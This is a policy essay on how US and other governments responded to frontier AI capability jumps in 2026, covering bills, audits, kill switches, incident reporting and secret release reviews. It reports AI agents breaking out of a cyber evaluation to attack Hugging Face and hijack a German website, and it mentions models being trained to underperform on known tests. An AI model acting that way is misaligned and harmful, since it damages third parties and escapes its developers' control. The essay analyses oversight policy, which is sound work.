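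Both defences work without cooperation from AI developers, so they are effective against open-weight, stolen and foreign models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) lists this kind of resilience among seven areas where the United States could prepare for automated AI research. Laws aimed only at frontier developers leave most of this work undone.

### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

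An external audit can catch a developer that runs poor tests or ignores its own safety policy. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies choose. The federation proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors.

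Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, see a market of auditors as a strength. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the group Fathom argues that AI moves too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers could keep up if they were accountable for real-world outcomes. Accountability for outcomes would work better for common failures than for rare catastrophes. A lenient auditor might have a clean record for years because nothing had gone wrong yet.

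A market for private audits may not be necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. But the government would need many more staff. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If the government does use private auditors, it could at least assign them to companies itself and pay them from a common fee.

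An embedded evaluator works inside the company instead of visiting before a release. This is the only measure discussed here that lets an outsider watch automated AI research as it happens, including work on models the company never sells. An evaluator could see, for example, that people had stopped checking most of the code an AI system writes for its successor.

During its months inside Anthropic under a voluntary arrangement, METR found an acceleration that released models hardly revealed, but Anthropic decided what the public could read about it. A law could give embedded evaluators the right to see internal models and report directly to a regulator. The law would still have to deal with evaluators who come to identify with the company's staff or hope to work there later, and rotating evaluators between companies would help only a little. Each evaluator with deep access would also be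 another person for thieves or foreign intelligence services to target.

### Incident reporting

Incident reports place little burden on developers and can warn others about a failure before it happens to them. Most reporting duties set a deadline. California generally allows 15 days after a developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours.

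These deadlines can't help until the developer notices the incident. OpenAI took until 20 July to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face a week earlier. A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have fallen on 23 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, so neither would have sped up disclosure. Better monitoring might have allowed OpenAI to disclose the attack a week earlier.

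The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline for reporting it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by the resulting harm, such as death or serious damage to property. An agent that breaks out of its test environment but does little damage might not count, although regulators would learn a great deal from it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two recent examples: OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Legal uncertainty may partly explain this. A better rule would cover near misses and perhaps protect companies that report them promptly from penalties for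 the mistake itself.

### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so nobody has to predict the threat or choose a trigger. It should encourage precautions that a regulator wouldn't think of. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such liability seems well suited to a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim had no contract with OpenAI and couldn't protect itself by choosing a different supplier.

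Liability is harder to apply when a criminal misuses a model, because a court has to decide how much of the harm the developer caused. Lawsuits also take years, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a federal blueprint for relying on liability to back up its other duties while stating it only as a general principle. Someone still has to turn that principle into a standard that courts can use.

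### Emergency stop orders

A stop order can end an attack that is under way or prevent one that looks imminent. It also cuts off everyone who relies on the model, possibly including hospitals or the defenders responding to the attack. It works on models that the developer runs on its own or rented computers, but not on copies that thieves have taken or the public has downloaded.

The main disagreement is over who may give the order and on what evidence. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer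 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Anthropic's own draft bill would limit the government much more. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, says the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent and foreseeable risk of a disaster, defined as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

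The need for a judge makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes, but the threshold is very high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading companies have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. The power could still be useful, because the bill refers to future risk and not past harm. But a government lawyer would have to show that a disaster of a particular size was close, which would be nearly impossible with evidence as thin as the trial of novices in biology laboratories. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

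The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that DHS would first consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

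Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but it's doubtful that the bill would cover that attack. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a cyber evaluation. Arguably, the incident occurred when the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of any test. A court might accept this, but a company would have good reason to argue that the incident occurred during testing.

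The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype. If the other was already on sale, the bill might cover it but not the prototype.

The bill may also miss new models. It covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means a single model and not a product line such as ChatGPT, a new model would have no such earnings, and the bill might not cover it until it was nearly obsolete. These gaps could make the bill miss the kind of event that prompted it, but lawmakers could fix them by covering internal models and defining an incident by where its effects occur.

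### Amodei's comparison with aviation

The best-known case for combining several of these instruments is Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He says that Anthropic favoured transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because the risks were still too unclear for lawmakers to target precisely, and disclosure would produce the evidence for more specific laws later. He thinks that Mythos Preview's cyber abilities supplied this evidence, and that governments should now regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

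Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

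The comparison with aviation suggests a stricter rule than the one Amodei proposes. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers, whereas his scheme would apparently let a company sell a model unless the government found it too dangerous. Aviation regulators can also learn from decades of crash investigations, while AI evaluators are still working out whether a model's success in attacking a simulated network predicts success against a real one. With tests this new, it would be hard to justify holding AI to aviation's standard of proof.

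Amodei's list still suits a targeted response because it names the threats and ties the government's power to them. Anthropic's draft bill seems narrower. In the published descriptions, automated research is no longer grounds for blocking a model. That omission is significant for anyone worried about a rapid jump, and it is odd because Anthropic's own research is accelerating.

By the end of November, Amodei had moved in the opposite direction. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. If a company builds a new generation every four months and needs each one to build the next, a 90-day wait would lengthen the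 cycle to seven months.

### The main bills and laws

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act the strongest federal proposals so far. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. The table compares them with the Kill Switch bill and with laws already passed.

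| | Trigger | Who could act, and how | Delay | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | A model fails government safety standards, or poses a serious and immediate danger | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external use; the commerce secretary can block them | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Bipartisan House discussion draft |
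| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Independent organisations test it; the new regulator must approve it | Each release waits for approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Auditors or officials find a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations review developers; the government can block models | Government has to license the reviewers first | Original bill in a House committee since July; revision outlined in November |
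| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing, involving a large commercial system | DHS can order a slowdown or shutdown | Rules due 90 days after enactment; incident reports within 15 days | In a House committee since July |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | The European Commission can demand information, test models, require fixes, restrict or recall models, and fine developers | Serious incidents need a report without undue delay | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
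| California, New York and Illinois laws | A large developer trains a frontier model, or a safety incident occurs | States enforce disclosure and incident reporting, without a general approval requirement for new models | California: 15 days to report, or 24 hours in an emergency; New York: 72 hours | California in force since January 2026; New York from January 2027; Illinois passed in 2026 |

The EU has the strongest powers of any jurisdiction in the table that has passed a law. The state laws mostly supply observations. SAFE comes closest of the American bills to a complete rule, but its 18-month delay is a serious weakness if progress is accelerating.

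Federal bills also have to get past President Trump, who opposes binding regulation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might win majorities that large. These measures appeal to both parties, probably because they are fairly cheap and specific. A licensing system would be much harder to pass.

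### SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE's most unusual power is over the pace of AI development. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the resources that go into frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

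A limit on the growth of capabilities would be hard to enforce. If CAISI told Anthropic to improve its models no more than 1.5 times as fast as before, it might be unable to tell whether Anthropic had complied, because METR's benchmark ratio for the company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. A limit on training compute would be much easier to check, but it would miss improvements from better algorithms, the kind automated research is most likely to produce.

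A requirement for human oversight is more promising, but its effect depends on the kind of review it requires. Suppose AI systems at a company propose 10,000 changes to its code each day, and a careful review of each change takes ten minutes. One person can review about 48 changes in an eight-hour day, so reviewing them all would take more than 200 people. A company might cut each review to 30 seconds and still report that a human had approved every change. A better rule would require careful review of a random sample, and of every change that affects safeguards or the training of the next model.

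Fist and colleagues would tie such limits to a threshold. Governments and developers would first work out when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, so they want to prepare the option without using it yet. This is closer to a targeted response than a standing limit on growth would be, but it requires someone to choose the threshold, and nobody has yet done so convincingly.

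### Where targeted response becomes licensing

A targeted rule differs most clearly from general licensing when nobody has found anything dangerous, because the developer can then go ahead without the permission that licensing would still require.

By this standard, the Kill Switch Act is targeted, apart from its sensible general requirement that companies be able to turn their systems off. The FRONTIER Act requires audits of every frontier developer, but it is still targeted because the audits are mainly for finding threats and developers don't need approval for each model. Amodei's June proposal is also targeted, as long as testing doesn't turn into an approval process.

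MONITOR goes beyond a targeted response because a developer would need approval for every advanced model. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close to doing the same. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would forbid the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer took part in federal testing. Taking part is less demanding than winning approval, but the requirement would depend on the size of the training run, not on any sign of danger.

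Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go much further by licensing companies as well as high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate, renewed every ten years. It would also have to recognise unions and stay out of businesses such as search and banking. These conditions may be justified, but they have little to do with stopping a particular attack or accident. The planned bill to ban superintelligent AI is not targeted at all.

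SAFE is harder to classify because its emergency orders are targeted, while its safety standards and tests apply to every frontier model before use. If a developer has to wait for evaluators to finish, the tests are a form of licensing in practice. SAFE's limits on growth could be targeted if CAISI imposed them only after finding a specific danger, but would be a general limit on AI development if CAISI applied them to everyone by default.

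A deadline could keep mandatory testing from turning into licensing. Evaluators might have 30 days to show that a model poses one of the listed dangers, and if they didn't, the developer could release it. But if three companies finished models in the same month and CAISI had enough staff to test only one, the other companies could release theirs untested. The Institute for Security and Technology says similarly that, under its federal blueprint, testing constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to do it. A government that wants to avoid licensing therefore has to spend more on evaluators or accept that it will sometimes miss the threats it meant to target.

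## What did governments do as capabilities jumped in 2026?

In 2026 the US government began deciding who could use some of the strongest AI models, although Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have given it this role. These decisions are a rough test of whether a government can respond to particular threats as they appear. If this approach works, each response should target a danger for which there is evidence, come before serious harm, and leave rival developers able to compete.

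### Claude Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. David Sacks later said on a podcast that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (Gorge News Center, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Sacks thought Amodei had alarmed everyone, but conceded that there was some truth in the warning.

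Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to give the model to any more organisations. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says officials were apparently worried that the model's hacking abilities would get into the wrong hands, and that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve both the government and more customers. The second concern has little to do with public safety, and a government that both uses a model and controls access to it may find it hard to separate these motives.

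The White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and no threshold for deciding when to try. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but it was already on bad terms with the administration, which had designated it a supply chain risk. (The White House was reportedly preparing guidance that would let agencies use Mythos Preview anyway.) Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

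The request responded to a threat within weeks and was reasonably well targeted, since it concerned one model with unusual abilities. It did little harm to competition, because OpenAI was free to start giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders that same week. It mainly hurt organisations that might have used Mythos Preview to fix their systems and now had to wait, with no published date or condition for wider access.

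### The order against Claude Fable 5 in June

The next intervention was much harsher. On 12 June, days after Anthropic had unveiled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reports that the order was an export control from the Commerce Department. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. It didn't choose the shutdown as a safety measure, though the government hadn't explicitly ordered it to cut off Americans.

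Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. The government cited national security for its order but gave no detailed public explanation. The general worry in Washington was that the models were too good at hacking, but the cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos said that "pretty much nobody" in his industry thought the order had a factual basis. Stamos can't speak for a whole industry, and officials may have had secret evidence. Still, a government that wants companies and the public to accept such an order should at least say what kind of attack it fears.

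On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the administration lifted the controls around the start of July. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the whole shutdown at 19 days. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, which is how staged release normally works.

The order came quickly but was badly targeted, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept his access while a hospital in London lost it. The government also acted after the release, when customers had already begun to rely on the models. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks learned without warning that a government decision could cut off their access to a critical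 supplier.

This episode damaged competition more than any of the others. A leading model typically topped Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so a 19-day shutdown could take up almost 40% of a developer's time in the lead. The order also applied only to Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the government. Without published criteria, it is hard to rule out that the administration was punishing the company, though these facts don't show that it was. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, thinks the government should be able to recall dangerous AI models, but he called this order "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

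### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI said it would limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. This time the request came from the White House, and AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

About 20 customers got access at first, and the government approved each one. The limited release lasted two weeks. The model didn't cross OpenAI's risk threshold, according to the company, and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. OpenAI cooperated but didn't want the arrangement to become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

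Altman has a commercial interest here, but he is right that picking customers creates its own problem. If officials approve one bank and not its rival, the approved bank can repair its systems sooner and gets a better tool for its other work. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, complained that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without any law or process. De Mooy reports that by August roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and the government still hadn't published how it chose them.

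Restricting both companies was fairer than restricting only Anthropic, but the treatment was far from equal. Anthropic received an order and lost all its users of the two models for at least two weeks, while OpenAI received a request and could start with 20 customers. OpenAI had shown officials its plans before the launch, which may have helped.

### Approval before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. It applies to models that meet secret thresholds for cyber capabilities. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. De Mooy adds that it couldn't have created such a system, because an executive order can only enforce powers that Congress has already granted. Although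 the framework isn't licensing on paper, Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

Officials obtained limits on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 by asking for them, and on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by imposing an export control. After June, every developer knew that a refusal might lead to an order. By late July, Hess (2026) was asking in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether the framework was really voluntary. "Approval before release" fairly describes how the government treats the strongest closed models, although no statute requires developers to get approval.

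The framework does have several parts of a targeted rule. It uses secret benchmarks to test models and secret thresholds to trigger a review by a group led by the NSA. The main gap is that it doesn't settle what happens on day 31. De Mooy argues that the developer should then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific law and gives its reasons. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler included a similar provision in a bill for mandatory NSA reviews. Developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

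The other gap is that nobody outside the process can check it. The White House finalised the framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy sued for information about it, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). There is a case for keeping some details secret, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. Neither reason justifies hiding the general thresholds or the number of models reviewed. De Mooy notes that export rules for encryption stated which key lengths required a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

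The framework exempts open-source models, according to leaked details in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relies on reporting by Axios. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind closed ones, so abilities that trigger a review in January could reach the public without one by the summer. The exemption would also give developers of open models an advantage over their closed rivals.

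The Blaze also reports that the framework limits AI company employees' use of a new model during the 30 days. If so, it may be the only American measure of 2026 that directly slows automated AI research, and it could lengthen a four-month development cycle to five months. The report deserves some caution because it is second-hand, and because it would be strange for a government that opposes slowing AI down to do so through a secret cybersecurity review.

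The framework took about four months to complete, counting from Amodei's warning in April. That is quick for a government, but it is also roughly how long AI time horizons take to double, by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate.

### Help for defenders

The June order also contained less-noticed measures to protect computer systems. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of national security and civilian government networks. It told the Department of Homeland Security to make AI-enabled defensive tools more widely available to operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also called for a clearinghouse to find, confirm and fix software flaws. Tech Policy Press reports that the White House announced one on 14 July, called Gold Eagle, to coordinate work on flaws discovered by AI.

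These measures fit a targeted approach better than anything else the administration did. They address a well-documented threat, started within about six weeks, and don't favour any developer. The announcement includes little about results. It would be useful to know how many flaws the clearinghouse has fixed and whether small utilities are getting the tools.

Other parts of the government's capacity got weaker. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, and CAISI's chief resigned in July, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Unpublished tests can still inform officials, but they don't help a hospital decide which threats to prepare for or Congress judge whether the tests are any good.

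### GPT-6 Astra in September

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and limited its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. The government had completed its framework by then, but the framework's secrecy makes it hard to know whether officials reviewed Astra, asked for these limits, or had no part in them.

Congress did little. The Senate was on holiday until 14 September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Astra was harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models. The day after the launch, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Restricting how customers use a model evidently doesn't ensure that the company will be open about what the model does in internal tests.

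The release is close to what supporters of targeted measures recommend. OpenAI held back the dangerous abilities from the first day and left the rest of the model available, and its rivals could carry on as before. But OpenAI set the threshold and made the judgement itself. Astra therefore shows that a cooperative developer can make such a release work, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a government could get a reluctant developer to do the same.

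### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain mainly tested the models. The UK AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview in April and published the results, including what the model couldn't do. A later report described an Anthropic model that had taken on multiple fake identities. Such testing is prompt, focuses on specific dangers and doesn't favour any developer. But it restricts nobody, so it can prevent harm only if a developer or another part of government acts on the findings.

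The European Commission could not enforce its powers over general-purpose models until August, after the first releases and the attack on Hugging Face. The incident with the German website happened inside the EU in May, and the press revealed it almost four months later. Stronger powers would not have helped while nobody outside OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

China had no control over American releases, and its part in the response was diplomatic. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for safety measures. The Fable order applied to foreign nationals in general, without distinguishing allies from adversaries. That seems unwise when the danger is cyberattack, because American companies depend on software and suppliers in allied countries, which also need defensive tools.

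### The White House accord

On 29 September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up teams to monitor their models' capabilities with robust internal controls, create an independent committee to oversee those teams, and work with independent external auditors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

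The accord became more definite on 3 December, when administration officials met the companies and the White House announced deadlines. iDNES.cz and the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which quotes the White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), report the following:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have internal teams and an external auditor in place. It should also announce a timetable for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
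- By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and the independent committee should hold a meeting. It will assess whether the companies are complying with the accord.

The technical controls are a sensible response to the attack at Hugging Face, but the deadline just to announce a timetable falls more than five months after it. The published commitments also don't specify what a company must do if an auditor finds something dangerous, or what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The accord might therefore produce useful observations, but it doesn't define which findings would require action or what that action would be.

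The accord has the advantage of being faster than legislation. Its December deadline came about three months after the signing, compared with SAFE's 18-month delay. If Congress later makes audits compulsory, companies that already have auditors can comply sooner. The accord also does not affect competition, because all six companies made the same promises and an auditor is a tiny expense for any of them.

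### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

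The force's task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI and the technology benefits Americans. A single coordinator could be useful after the confusion in June, when the Commerce Department and the White House dealt with two similar models in different ways. But the task is too broad to be a response to any particular threat, and promoting an industry can conflict with checking it. So far the force's most concrete contribution to safety is the December deadline for hiring auditors.

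The Justice Department followed on 5 November with a Super Intelligence Task Force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. One of its two leaders is Stanley Woodward, the department's antitrust chief. The task force has a clearer target than Clayton's group, and theft of models is a real danger. However, its announced purpose concerns outsiders who attack or misuse AI, but in the summer's main incidents, nobody outside the companies was telling the agents to attack.

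### The argument over self-policing

The administration and its allies gave several reasons for leaving most of the work to companies. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that developers could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to. He said a moratorium, however, would make America lose its lead over China. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took this to mean that he probably wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. AP reports that he also sees AI as driving the American stock market.

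Johnson's argument about China is a reasonable objection to a moratorium but a weak objection to mandatory testing. The administration already asks companies to accept a review of up to 30 days, so making the review compulsory would add almost no burden for companies that cooperate.

Trump has a point about existing powers, since the Commerce Department took two leading models off the market without a new law. But it had to use a rule about foreigners to address a concern about hacking, which led to a shutdown for everyone. Criminal law mostly applies after harm has been done. The administration relied on requests for most of what it wanted from developers, which suggests that its existing powers weren't a very good fit.

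Critics mainly argue that voluntary measures go only as far as companies let them. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued this two weeks before the accord, and complained that companies hadn't been fully open about times they had lost control of unreleased models. OpenAI's silence about the German website supports them. Gottheimer adds that private testing organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren cites the scandal over Nvidia's chip sales as a sign that technology executives can't police themselves, though that case is about export controls and is weak evidence of how a developer would handle a dangerous model.

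Perhaps the most persuasive criticism comes from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican. He told reporters he was glad that the administration was informally doing some testing of AI, but wanted "a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue. Even people who think officials made good decisions in 2026 can accept this criticism, because a practice that depends on one administration's relations with a few companies can change suddenly.

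Congress hadn't offered a working alternative. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Florida sought on its own to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

### A new Congress in January

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some Republicans are also concerned about AI. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

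The new majority can investigate much sooner than it can legislate, because investigations don't require Trump's signature. Committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, and Democrats and outside groups have already signalled that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents will be on the agenda. The chairs could also demand to see the secret review framework, in private if necessary, and ask how officials chose the approved customers.

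Passing a law is harder. Trump can veto it, and lawmakers haven't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Her plan, set out in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have independent auditors check that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models, and would require reports when developers lose control of AI agents. This would write the informal practice of 2026 into law and open more of it to the public. Until such a plan becomes law, the strongest models will go through a review that officials can change or drop at any time.

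## Can a response that waits for the threat arrive in time?

A targeted response can't start until officials have found a threat, so it starts later than a general rule would. People who favour waiting count this as an advantage, because a government that acts later knows more. But by the time officials have agreed on a measure and put it into effect, anyone who wants the dangerous capability may already have it.

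### The case for regulating late

Dean Ball set out the case for waiting in a 2025 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. He had recently left the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. He doesn't think AI is overhyped, and in the interview he put the chance of some form of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more.

Ball's main argument is that regulation creates path dependency. Companies and agencies organise themselves around a law, which makes it hard to change even when it turns out to be wrong. His example is open-weight models. They might stop a few giant companies from dominating everyone else, or they might be a terrible idea, and he didn't think anyone knew enough to say. A government that restricted them early and guessed wrong could lock in the concentration of power it should have prevented.

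He is also unsure how AI systems will learn new skills on the job. Developers might let a model consult a much longer record of its past work, in which case rules for today's models would mostly still fit. Or they might let the model keep changing its own parameters, in which case a test before release would be a poor guide to what it could do a month later.

Ball also fears that interest groups would take over an early regulator. If Congress set up an office to prevent catastrophes, teachers' unions or therapists might press it to protect teaching and therapy jobs from AI.

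Some early rules have aged badly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

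Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported its lighter successor, SB 53, a year later, partly because OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, convinced him that capabilities would soon rise quickly. He noted that the delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented, but one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence when catastrophes are rare. The timing is also less encouraging than Ball suggests, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about 16 months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, even though the law was fairly uncontroversial.

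Ball makes exceptions for problems that are already well defined. He thinks governments were right to prepare post-quantum encryption before anyone had a computer that could break the old kind, and he puts much of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same group. So he would build defences now but wait before governing AI systems as a whole. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that a government can learn from early rules and improve them, and that AI will always be changing too quickly for anyone to see it clearly. But he conceded that governments are bad at revising their rules.

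### Waiting for human-level systems

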